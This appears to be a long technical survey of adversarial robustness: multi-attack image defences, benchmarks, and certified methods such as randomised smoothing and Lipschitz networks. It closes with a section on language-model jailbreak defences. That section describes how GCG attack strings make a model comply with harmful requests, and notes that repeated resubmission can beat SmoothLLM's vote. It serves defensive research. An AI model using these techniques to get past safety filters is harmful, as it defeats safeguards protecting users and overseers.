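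A more sophisticated classifier cannot do better on average across the two changes. When the correct answer is +1, the ℓ∞ change leaves the reliable input pointing to +1 but makes the noisy inputs point to −1. When the correct answer is −1, flipping the reliable input produces the same pattern, because the noisy inputs already point to −1. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier cannot distinguish them, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracies under the two changes must therefore add up to 100%, so their average is 50%, the same as guessing.

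Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. The rotations and shifts move the reliable input to a different position among the noisy ones. A classifier that ignores every position where the reliable input might end up has to rely on the noisy inputs, which the ℓ∞ attacker controls.

The proof holds only for this kind of data and for perturbation budgets large enough to reverse the evidence completely. Tramèr and Boneh accept that real data are much more complicated and that such examples don't necessarily show that adversarial perturbations are unavoidable. The conflict was much milder in their own results on photographs. Without any conflict, a single network could at best have matched the weaker of the two specialists, with 66.2% accuracy under both attacks. The network trained on both attacks reached 61.1%, about 5 points lower. Limited data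 may explain some of that gap, because this network made no errors on its training images and lost accuracy only on new ones.

### Average accuracy and union accuracy

Researchers summarise results for several attacks in two main ways. Average accuracy is the model's mean accuracy across the attacks. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, so it measures protection against an attacker who can pick the most damaging of these attacks for each image.

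A hypothetical model classifies 60% of images correctly under a noise attack, 55% under a rotation and 30% under a colour shift. Its average accuracy is 48.3%. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three attacks, is at most 30%. It reaches 30% only if every image classified correctly under the colour shift is also classified correctly under the other two attacks. It could also be 0%, because the 40% of images misclassified under the noise attack might include all of that 30%. To calculate union accuracy, a tester therefore has to record which images the model misclassifies under each attack.

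In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the network trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had a union accuracy of 61.1%, meaning that it classified that share of images correctly under both attacks. The upper limit was 62.5%, its accuracy under the attack it resisted less well, so nearly all the images that survived that attack also survived the other. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for attacks that differ more than ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise do.

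Union accuracy also covers only attackers who use one kind of change at a time. An attacker could use half of a rotation budget and half of a noise budget on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixtures on a network trained on both rotations and ℓ∞ noise, and its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their theory, which predicts that for a linear classifier, a mixture of two norms is no stronger than the better of the two attacks.

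### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types made changes limited by the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Of the other six, one shifted colours, two moved pixels, two altered the image's JPEG encoding, and one stayed within a limit on perceived difference. None of the models had been trained on all nine types.

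Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each model with a small network trained specifically against the attack in question. The score is

100 × the model's accuracy / the specialist's accuracy.

A model with 30% accuracy under an attack scores 50 if the specialist has 60%. The best average score was 67.8, for a network trained on all three norms with extra data. The runner-up scored 65.4 despite training only on ℓ2 changes, using a million generated images. So protection does carry over, on average, to a fair number of other attacks.

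The worst-case results were very different, because every model failed almost completely against at least one attack. The best worst-case score was 3.3. Since the specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model with that score classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. A program that always answered "cat" would still be right 10% of the time under any attack, because it ignores the image.

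This is a severe test. Its strongest ℓ∞ attacks, for example, used about three times the usual budget, and dividing by the specialist's accuracy only partly corrects for that. But large budgets did not cause all the failures. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist, and the best average scores against the two types of these attacks, across all strengths, were only 38.5 and 50.4.

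Several methods that improve robustness to a single norm did not reliably extend that robustness to other attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on perceptual attacks, the two smaller sizes generally scored higher, perhaps because the larger ones overfitted to the training attack. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because robustness to one of the pixel-moving attacks declined. Training on extra generated images also raised the average but did not improve the worst case. More recently, Talluri reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models.

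### Training on several norms

One remedy is to train on every kind of perturbation that matters. The simplest version runs each attack on each training image and learns from all the results. Another also runs every attack but learns only from the most damaging result, which targets union accuracy more directly. Both need more computation with each added attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, search for the most damaging change in a single run. At every PGD step, their method tries a step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

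Training on several norms can also produce false robustness. Tramèr and Boneh found this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are completely black. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 learned filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3, so an attacker with that budget cannot activate them by changing a black pixel. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels above 0.3, but the filter's gradient is zero until they get there, so PGD has no gradient to indicate which pixels to raise. The network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under an attack that used no gradients. Networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters, and the better one had a union accuracy of just 52.4%.

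Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, try to reduce the conflict between norms. They noticed that a network trained on ℓ∞ changes loses much of its robustness to them after a single pass through the training images with ℓ1 attacks. Their method handles each batch as follows:

1. It makes an ℓ∞ version and an ℓ1 version of every image.
2. It picks out the images that the network still classifies correctly in the ℓ∞ version.
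3. For these images, it penalises any difference between the network's predictions on the two versions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. It adds the ordinary loss on whichever version of each image is more damaging.

Step 2 keeps the network from copying its own mistakes. When training from scratch, RAMP also compares the weight updates from ordinary and adversarial training and keeps the useful parts of the ordinary updates, which helps accuracy on unaltered images.

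A small network trained with RAMP on CIFAR-10 had 81.2% ordinary accuracy and 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Fine-tuning adversarially trained networks with RAMP gave union accuracy of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. AutoAttack is not tailored to RAMP, but it is a reasonable test because RAMP produces an ordinary network with no added randomness or filters. Jiang and Singh also tested other attacks that were not used in training. Union accuracy against these was 26.1%, so training on three norms gave some protection against new attacks, but much less than against attacks in those three norms.

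### Training on perceived difference

A different approach replaces the norm with a measure closer to human judgement. In 2021 Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training, which uses a distance called LPIPS, computed by passing two images through a trained network and comparing its internal responses. Images that look alike tend to be close by this measure even if many of their pixel values differ, so a single limit on the distance can cover some noise, colour shifts and distortions.

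Dai and colleagues describe these networks as significantly robust to norm-limited changes, colour shifts and pixel movements that the networks had not been trained on. Two such networks had the best worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench, 3.3 and 3.0, but these scores are still extremely low. The two networks were also only about 72% accurate on unaltered images, which was among the lowest accuracies in the comparison.

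The better of the two also used variation regularisation, which penalises large differences between the network's outputs for any two altered versions of the same image. The small gain from 3.0 to 3.3 might have other causes. A perceptual budget covers more kinds of change than a norm does, but it still depends on how one network measures similarity.

### Purifying blurs, patches and distortions

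Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure are meant to remove small changes added to each pixel. A blur or distortion can change many pixels by a large amount, and a purifier that treats the difference as noise may rebuild the wrong picture. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, instead try to work out which perturbation produced the image. They assume that the received image is f(x, p), where x is the clean image, f is a known operation such as blurring, and p stands for its unknown settings. The purifier searches for the x and p that minimise

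‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(p) + λ₂ · ‖received image − f(x, p)‖².

D is a diffusion model that removes noise, so the first term is small when x looks like a natural image. The function φ penalises strong perturbations. The last term makes the perturbed x match the received image, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. For a blurred road sign, the method searches for a natural-looking sharp sign and a mild blur that together reproduce the picture. It adjusts the two alternately, usually for 500 rounds.

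When given the type of attack, NAPPure averaged 73.9% accuracy across four types on images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, compared with 47.6% for DiffPure. Its advantage was largest for distortions (51.4% against 21.9%) and patches (74.2% against 46.3%). A version given only the four possible types averaged 59.3%. On CIFAR-10, that version averaged 59.7%, barely above DiffPure's 57.8%, so most of the benefit there depended on being given the exact type.

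Nan and colleagues did not hold out any type of attack entirely, but they did vary the strength. Accuracy on traffic signs was 68.0% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels and 85.2% with patches of 5 by 5. They also combined all four kinds of change, each at reduced strength. The version of their method that was not given the type of change was 54.5% accurate, compared with 30.0% for DiffPure. This result is promising because real attackers can combine changes, but the method had all four operations built in.

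The attacks may also have been too weak. Nan and colleagues describe them as white-box, but do not report averaging over the purifier's random draws or explain how the attack computed gradients through so many rounds. In their CIFAR-10 test, DiffPure kept 79.1% accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, compared with 45.8% in the stronger test by Li, Sun and colleagues. The two tests used different diffusion models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points. NAPPure's figures therefore need a similarly strong test before anyone can treat them as robust accuracy against a capable attacker.

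Defenders also struggle to predict what adversarial patches on real objects will look like. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the systems that self-driving cars use to find road signs and pedestrians. It reports that patches with smooth textures got past a filter that targets sharp changes in colour, and that realistic patches with irregular shapes defeated another filter designed mainly for square ones. The paper's own defence does not depend on a list of known patches. It trains only on unaltered images, then generates several slightly different detectors for each video frame and combines their results. The random numbers used to generate the detectors must stay secret, since even the strongest attacker the paper considers does not know them.

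### Sorting attacks by frequency

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives another explanation for why robustness to noise and robustness to colour shifts can conflict. To tell classes apart, a model has to respond to changes in some task-relevant direction u. Its gradient must be small overall to resist noise, and must have no component in the colour directions to resist colour shifts. If u lies partly in those directions, a model that resists colour shifts cannot use that part of u, so it needs a larger gradient elsewhere to keep the same response, which makes it less robust to noise.

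With Euclidean lengths, the smallest gradient that gives a response of C to u has length C/‖u‖. If the model must also ignore colour, the length becomes C divided by the distance from u to the colour directions. If u has length 1 and is at an angle of 30 degrees to those directions, the distance is 0.5, so the gradient must be twice as long and small ℓ2 perturbations can have twice the effect. This argument applies only to very small changes, and we can't use it to predict how large the conflict will be in a real network.

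TaFD is designed to avoid the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. Noise attacks mostly change fine detail, which corresponds to high spatial frequencies, while colour shifts change large areas evenly. TaFD groups its training attacks by these frequency patterns. A small classifier predicts which group a new image belongs to and sends it through filters trained for that group.

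The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for four methods that Xie and colleagues trained on the same seven attacks. Two of the attacks add noise, and the other five, including ACE, change colours. MNG is an earlier method that trains on several attacks and adds learned noise. The last column gives each method's lowest accuracy across the seven attacks, which is an upper bound on its union accuracy.

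| Method | ℓ∞ noise | ACE | Average of seven | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all attacks equally | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% | 7.3% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% | 13.6% |

TaFD is the most balanced of the four, but an attacker who could choose among the seven attacks would succeed on at least 86% of images. Xie and colleagues report only the average. TaFD had the highest average in five of their six main comparisons. The exception was Tiny-ImageNet with the same type of network, where MNG averaged 14.1% and TaFD 12.2%. The results for RAMP are harder to interpret, because its accuracy under ℓ∞ noise was 25.5% on CIFAR-100 but only 3.3% on CIFAR-10, which is normally the easier dataset. Xie and colleagues may not have found good training settings for RAMP.

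The frequency filters account for only part of the gain. The average was 26.0% without sorting the attacked images, 29.4% with sorting and ordinary filters, and 31.9% with sorting and frequency filters. A second set of experiments added pixel movements and changes made with a generative model, and TaFD again had the highest averages. But it had trained on those attacks too, so no experiment tested it on a type of attack absent from its training.

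Xie and colleagues tested an attack designed for TaFD. The step that chooses a group has no usable gradient, so they used BPDA to approximate one. They designed the attack to cause both a wrong classification and a wrong choice of group. It often sent images to the wrong group, but accuracy was no lower than under the plain attack. They conclude that changing an image enough to send it to the wrong group weakens the attack.

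Another possibility is that the attack combined its two aims badly, a problem Carlini and Wagner encountered with detectors. A more convincing test would target the group that is easiest to attack for each image and would include a gradient-free attack. The colour attacks also used the same small number of steps in testing as in training, so stronger versions might lower those results.

### Updating a defence when a new attack appears

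All of these methods are meant to prepare a model for every attack before anyone uses it. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) argues that researchers should also plan for attacks that succeed. Under its proposed goal, continual adaptive robustness, a model may do worse against a newly discovered attack for a limited time, but must then recover without losing its protection against earlier attacks.

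*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) expresses the goal as two limits on the model's loss. The looser limit applies for a set period after a new attack is discovered, and the stricter one applies at all other times. Both limits use each image's loss under the worst attack known so far, so the goal is union robustness rather than average robustness across attacks.

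Their method starts with ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs, then trains for another 10 epochs whenever a new attack appears. This is much cheaper than starting again, but the model may forget how to resist earlier attacks. To reduce forgetting, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the loss at both stages:

λ × the average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖.

Here h(x) is the model's list of class scores for an image x, x′ is an altered version of the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is close to TRADES, which penalises changes in the model's probabilities instead of its scores.

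A theorem gives some reason to expect the penalty's protection to carry over to other attacks. It limits how much a model's losses under two attacks can differ. The limit is a constant times the sum of the average distances that each attack can move the model's scores, plus a term for sampling error. If both attacks barely move the scores, the model must do about equally well against both. But carry-over isn't guaranteed, because penalising one attack directly reduces only that attack's distance, and an unknown attack could still move the scores a long way.

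In experiments that introduced attacks one after another, the penalty raised union accuracy across ℓ2 changes, pixel movements and colour shifts by 5.48 percentage points. Dai and colleagues also tested more than 100 combinations of 12 attack types, nine of which were not limited by a norm. Penalising the effect of random noise takes less computation and helped in the initial training, but the adversarial version of the penalty was needed to preserve robustness during later updates.

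The model's initial training did not include the new attacks, so this design is a more direct test of whether protection carries over than the experiments with TaFD or NAPPure. After an update, though, the model has trained on the new attack, and its accuracy against that attack no longer measures protection against unknown attacks. The recovery period also begins only when the defender discovers an attack, so a model could meet the definition while an attacker was using an undiscovered method.

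## What do mathematical guarantees of robustness cover?

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies in the last three sections, but not an accuracy backed by certificates. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. One way to get a certificate is to add random noise to an image many times and count how often the model gives each answer. The other is to calculate a limit on how much a perturbation can change the network's outputs.

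### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate from any classifier that copes well with noise. The new "smoothed" classifier gives whichever answer the original would give most often if the image had random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to it. The procedure for one image is:

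1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the true probability of that class. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, this bound had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the certified ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

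Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal random variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For comparison, an ℓ2 budget of 1 lets an attacker change a single value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The formula comes from asking how much harm a shift of length r could do. When the attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The tester knows only that the winning class covers at least a share p of the original cloud. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with the attacker heading straight for it. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so after the shift the winning class still covers a share of

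Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

The winning class's share stays above half if the shift's length, r, is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a shift of length 1 could lower the share from 99% to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 could lower it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that σΦ⁻¹(p) is the largest radius anyone can certify from p alone.

Smoothing's guarantee is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that noise stops protecting a classifier once the classifier has adapted to it, because smoothing does not rely on confusing the attacker. If the original classifier is linear, the smoothed one gives the same answers, and the certificate measures the input's distance from the decision boundary.

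### Why the number of samples limits the radius

Even if all n noisy copies get the same answer, the true probability might be slightly below 1. If it were q, the chance of n identical answers would be qⁿ. Setting this equal to the permitted failure rate α gives p = α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the limits are:

| Noisy copies | Highest possible p | Largest possible radius |
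|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds less to the radius than the one before. Adding noise raises the maximum radius proportionally, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a diffusion model to clean each copy before classification. The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

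| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 7.3% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5. They don't show that attacks succeed at those distances.

Sun and colleagues' method chooses a noise level for each image. One smoothed model picks the level and certifies that nearby images would get the same level. A second smoothed model then classifies the image with that amount of noise. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the total chance of failure is the sum of theirs. The method certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75, so a single system covered a wide range of radii. But a fixed noise level of 0.25 certified more images at radius 0.5 (57.0%).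 Choosing the noise for each image is therefore most useful when the designer does not know which radius will matter.

Certification is also slow. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds for their own method. At 14 seconds each, certifying all 10,000 test images would take about 39 hours on their graphics card. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and certified only 500, so their certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

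### Why smoothing does poorly in the ℓ∞ norm

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change each of an image's d values by up to ε, which gives a total change of ℓ2 length up to ε√d. Dividing the radius of an ℓ2 certificate by √d therefore converts it to an ℓ∞ certificate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 guarantees protection against changes of up to about 5.3/255 to every value. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only about 0.8/255. That is less than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, so changing every value by one step would fall outside the guarantee.

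Cohen and colleagues hoped that another kind of noise might suit other norms better. Within a year, several papers showed that changing the noise gains little for ℓ∞. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier must have variance proportional to d for nearly all pixels. In a large enough image, this noise hides the content. The paper concluded that using Gaussian noise and dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for a broad class of noise distributions, and found that uniform noise is even worse, because its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

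Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because noise averages out over neighbouring pixels. Enlarging an image fourfold in each direction spreads one pixel's information over 16 pixels. Noise with four times the standard deviation then does about the same damage, so the certified ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. The ℓ∞ guarantee, which is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, stays the same because √d also grows fourfold. Real photographs benefit less, because their extra pixels also carry detail needed for classification. Researchers have used similar noise levels for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is smaller for ImageNet, which has larger images.

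These limits assume that the tester knows only how often each class wins. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states this condition, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues that more information about the classifier can give larger radii. One method gets this information by also sampling from a second noise distribution. The review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reports a proof that this method can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows with √d, which would cancel the loss in the conversion. However, an earlier method that used many more measurements of the classifier was 100 times slower than ordinary smoothing.

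### Bounding the network's outputs

The other route needs no random sampling. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range that the budget allows for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could produce. If the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the final range, the image has a certificate.

IBP's ranges are valid but often too wide. Suppose a network has inputs of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. Unit A adds the inputs, so it ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. Unit B subtracts the second input from the first, so it ranges from 0 to 0.4. The correct class's lead is A − B − 0.5. IBP combines the lowest A with the highest B and gets a lead of −0.1, so it cannot certify the image. But A − B is always twice the second input, so the true lead is never below 0.1 and no attack within the budget can succeed.

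An exact method would account for this, but exact verification of ordinary networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Designers therefore make the bounds useful by training networks to minimise the worst loss that the ranges allow, instead of the loss that PGD finds. These networks are easier to certify but usually much less accurate on unaltered images.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four such training methods, mainly on a seven-layer network. They tuned every method in the same way and looked at the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, the newer methods did better than their designers had reported. For changes of up to 8/255, the oldest method was still among the best for some trade-offs, and they found only marginal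 progress since this kind of training began.

Many researchers choose their training settings by looking at results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images instead, every method's results were worse. The certificates for the test images are still valid, but the published certified accuracies overstate how many new images would get one.

Verifying the trained networks also takes a lot of computing. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change how the methods compared.

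### Bounding the network's sensitivity

A simpler calculation uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a network can magnify any change to its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how it gives an ℓ2 certificate from a single run of the network:

R = (highest score − second highest score) / (L√2).

If the two scores are 0.9 and 0.4 and L is 1, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The √2 is included because the attacker can lower one score while raising the other.

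For an ordinary network, the exact value of L is unknown. Multiplying the constants of all its layers gives a safe upper limit, but it is usually too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each triple some change give a limit of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, even if no change triples at every layer. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a change without lengthening it. They also train the network to give the correct class a wide lead, although a wide lead is not enough on its own. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 on one photograph disappeared within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph.

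*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Its training method keeps the matrices orthogonal as it updates them. The network shifts some of its internal channels by one position instead of using convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels. These shifts preserve lengths exactly. The table shows LipNeXt's best certified accuracies at small ℓ2 radii. The CIFAR networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

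| Test images | No perturbation | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

Wider networks consistently did better. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping after 64 layers. The approach does not yet extend well to transformers, the design behind most language models, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

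Smoothing still certifies more images at larger ℓ2 radii. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' best network had 22.4% certified accuracy. Smoothing with a diffusion model had 52.4% in Sun and colleagues' tests, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues' smoothing in 2019. However, smoothing needs thousands of runs per image, and there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

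An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues' method certified 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, while Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet, covering a budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1. The largest possible radius with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies is 3.8, so smoothing at that level could not certify any images, while the best adversarially trained network had 59.7% robust accuracy.

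This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 covers many changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. It also covers the largest changes that budget allows, which attacks may not use. The PGD perturbations that Liu and Wei measured at 8/255 had an average ℓ2 length of only 1.08. IBP needs no conversion because it certifies the ℓ∞ budget directly, but its results at 8/255 are also modest. Kaulen and colleagues set the minimum for a network worth considering at 25% certified accuracy and 40% ordinary accuracy.

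Certified accuracy also depends on the images being classified. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25. At the same radius on CIFAR-10, none of the systems in Sun and colleagues' main comparison certified more than 20% of images.

A network can have low certified accuracy and still be hard to attack. On many images, adversarially trained networks resist every known attack that uses perturbations of up to 8/255, although nobody can prove that they would resist all others.

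### What a certificate leaves open

A valid certificate guarantees that no attack within its radius can change the model's prediction, which removes the instability that re-testing found in many other defences. But the radius is small compared with many ordinary edits. Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image is a change of ℓ2 length 9.8, far beyond any radius above. Researchers can certify robustness to other kinds of change, such as a limited number of edits to a text, but each kind needs its own proof.

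A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Testers can exclude such mistakes from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, but someone using the system doesn't know them.

With smoothing, the guarantee can occasionally fail by chance. Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. This objection seems too strong, because lowering the rate has a fairly small effect on the radius. In the example with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, allowing one failure in a million instead of one in a thousand reduces the largest possible radius from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

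Abstention is a more practical problem. Someone who needs only an answer, not a certificate, can use far fewer copies, but the classifier then abstains more often. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies but abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also bring the top two classes almost level with a change just inside the certified radius. This makes the classifier abstain much more often, although it won't give a wrong answer.

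Finally, the program that calculates the certificate may contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable flaws in the published code for one Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although nearly all of them had adversarial perturbations within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops too early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Rounding can cause similar errors. Hu and colleagues' training method uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, so whether its certificates are valid depends on how accurately the computer has kept each matrix orthogonal.

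## Do random edits to a prompt protect a language model?

Several defences for language models adapt randomised smoothing to text by combining the model's answers to randomly edited copies of a prompt. They rely on automated jailbreaks being fragile. The best-known of these jailbreaks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens (words or pieces of words) in that string until the model complies. The finished string is usually gibberish that stops working if it is changed slightly. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the string's characters could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

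### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM does not need to know where the attack string is, or whether there is one. It handles each prompt as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt, often ten.
2. It edits each copy at random. In the "swap" version, it picks q% of the characters in the whole prompt and replaces each with a random character. Other versions insert extra characters or overwrite one continuous stretch, called a patch.
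3. The language model answers every copy.
4. A separate judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

If the edits have broken the attack, the user gets a refusal. A user who makes an ordinary request gets an answer to an edited copy of it.

In the original tests, Robey and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and two open models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With swap edits and more than six copies, GCG succeeded on less than 1% of requests against either model. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters swapped, reduced the rates to 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

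Some of the measurements depended on which judge classified the replies. With few copies and 20% of characters edited, the attack seemed to succeed more often than with lighter edits. But the models often replied that the prompt was a meaningless series of words and symbols, which some judges count as a jailbreak.

### How the vote works

Let α be the probability that a single edited copy defeats the attack. If the copies are independent, the probability that the vote defeats it is

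Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, five are enough to stop the attack, because a jailbreak needs a strict majority.

| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | Vote of 10 copies | Vote of 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

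Voting over many edited copies of a prompt makes the defence nearly certain to work if most copies defeat the attack, but nearly certain to fail if most do not.

The table also assumes that the attacker tries only once. Resubmitting a prompt weakens the vote just as it weakens image purifiers. At α = 0.6, an attacker who submits the same prompt ten times has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

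### RA-LLM, JailGuard and erase-and-check

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM, which deletes tokens instead of changing characters. RA-LLM first runs the model on the original prompt and stops if the model refuses. Otherwise, it makes 20 copies of the prompt, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and checks the first few words of each answer for a refusal. If the model refuses more than 20% of the copies, RA-LLM rejects the prompt. If not, it returns the answer to the original prompt, so the deletions do not degrade the answer.

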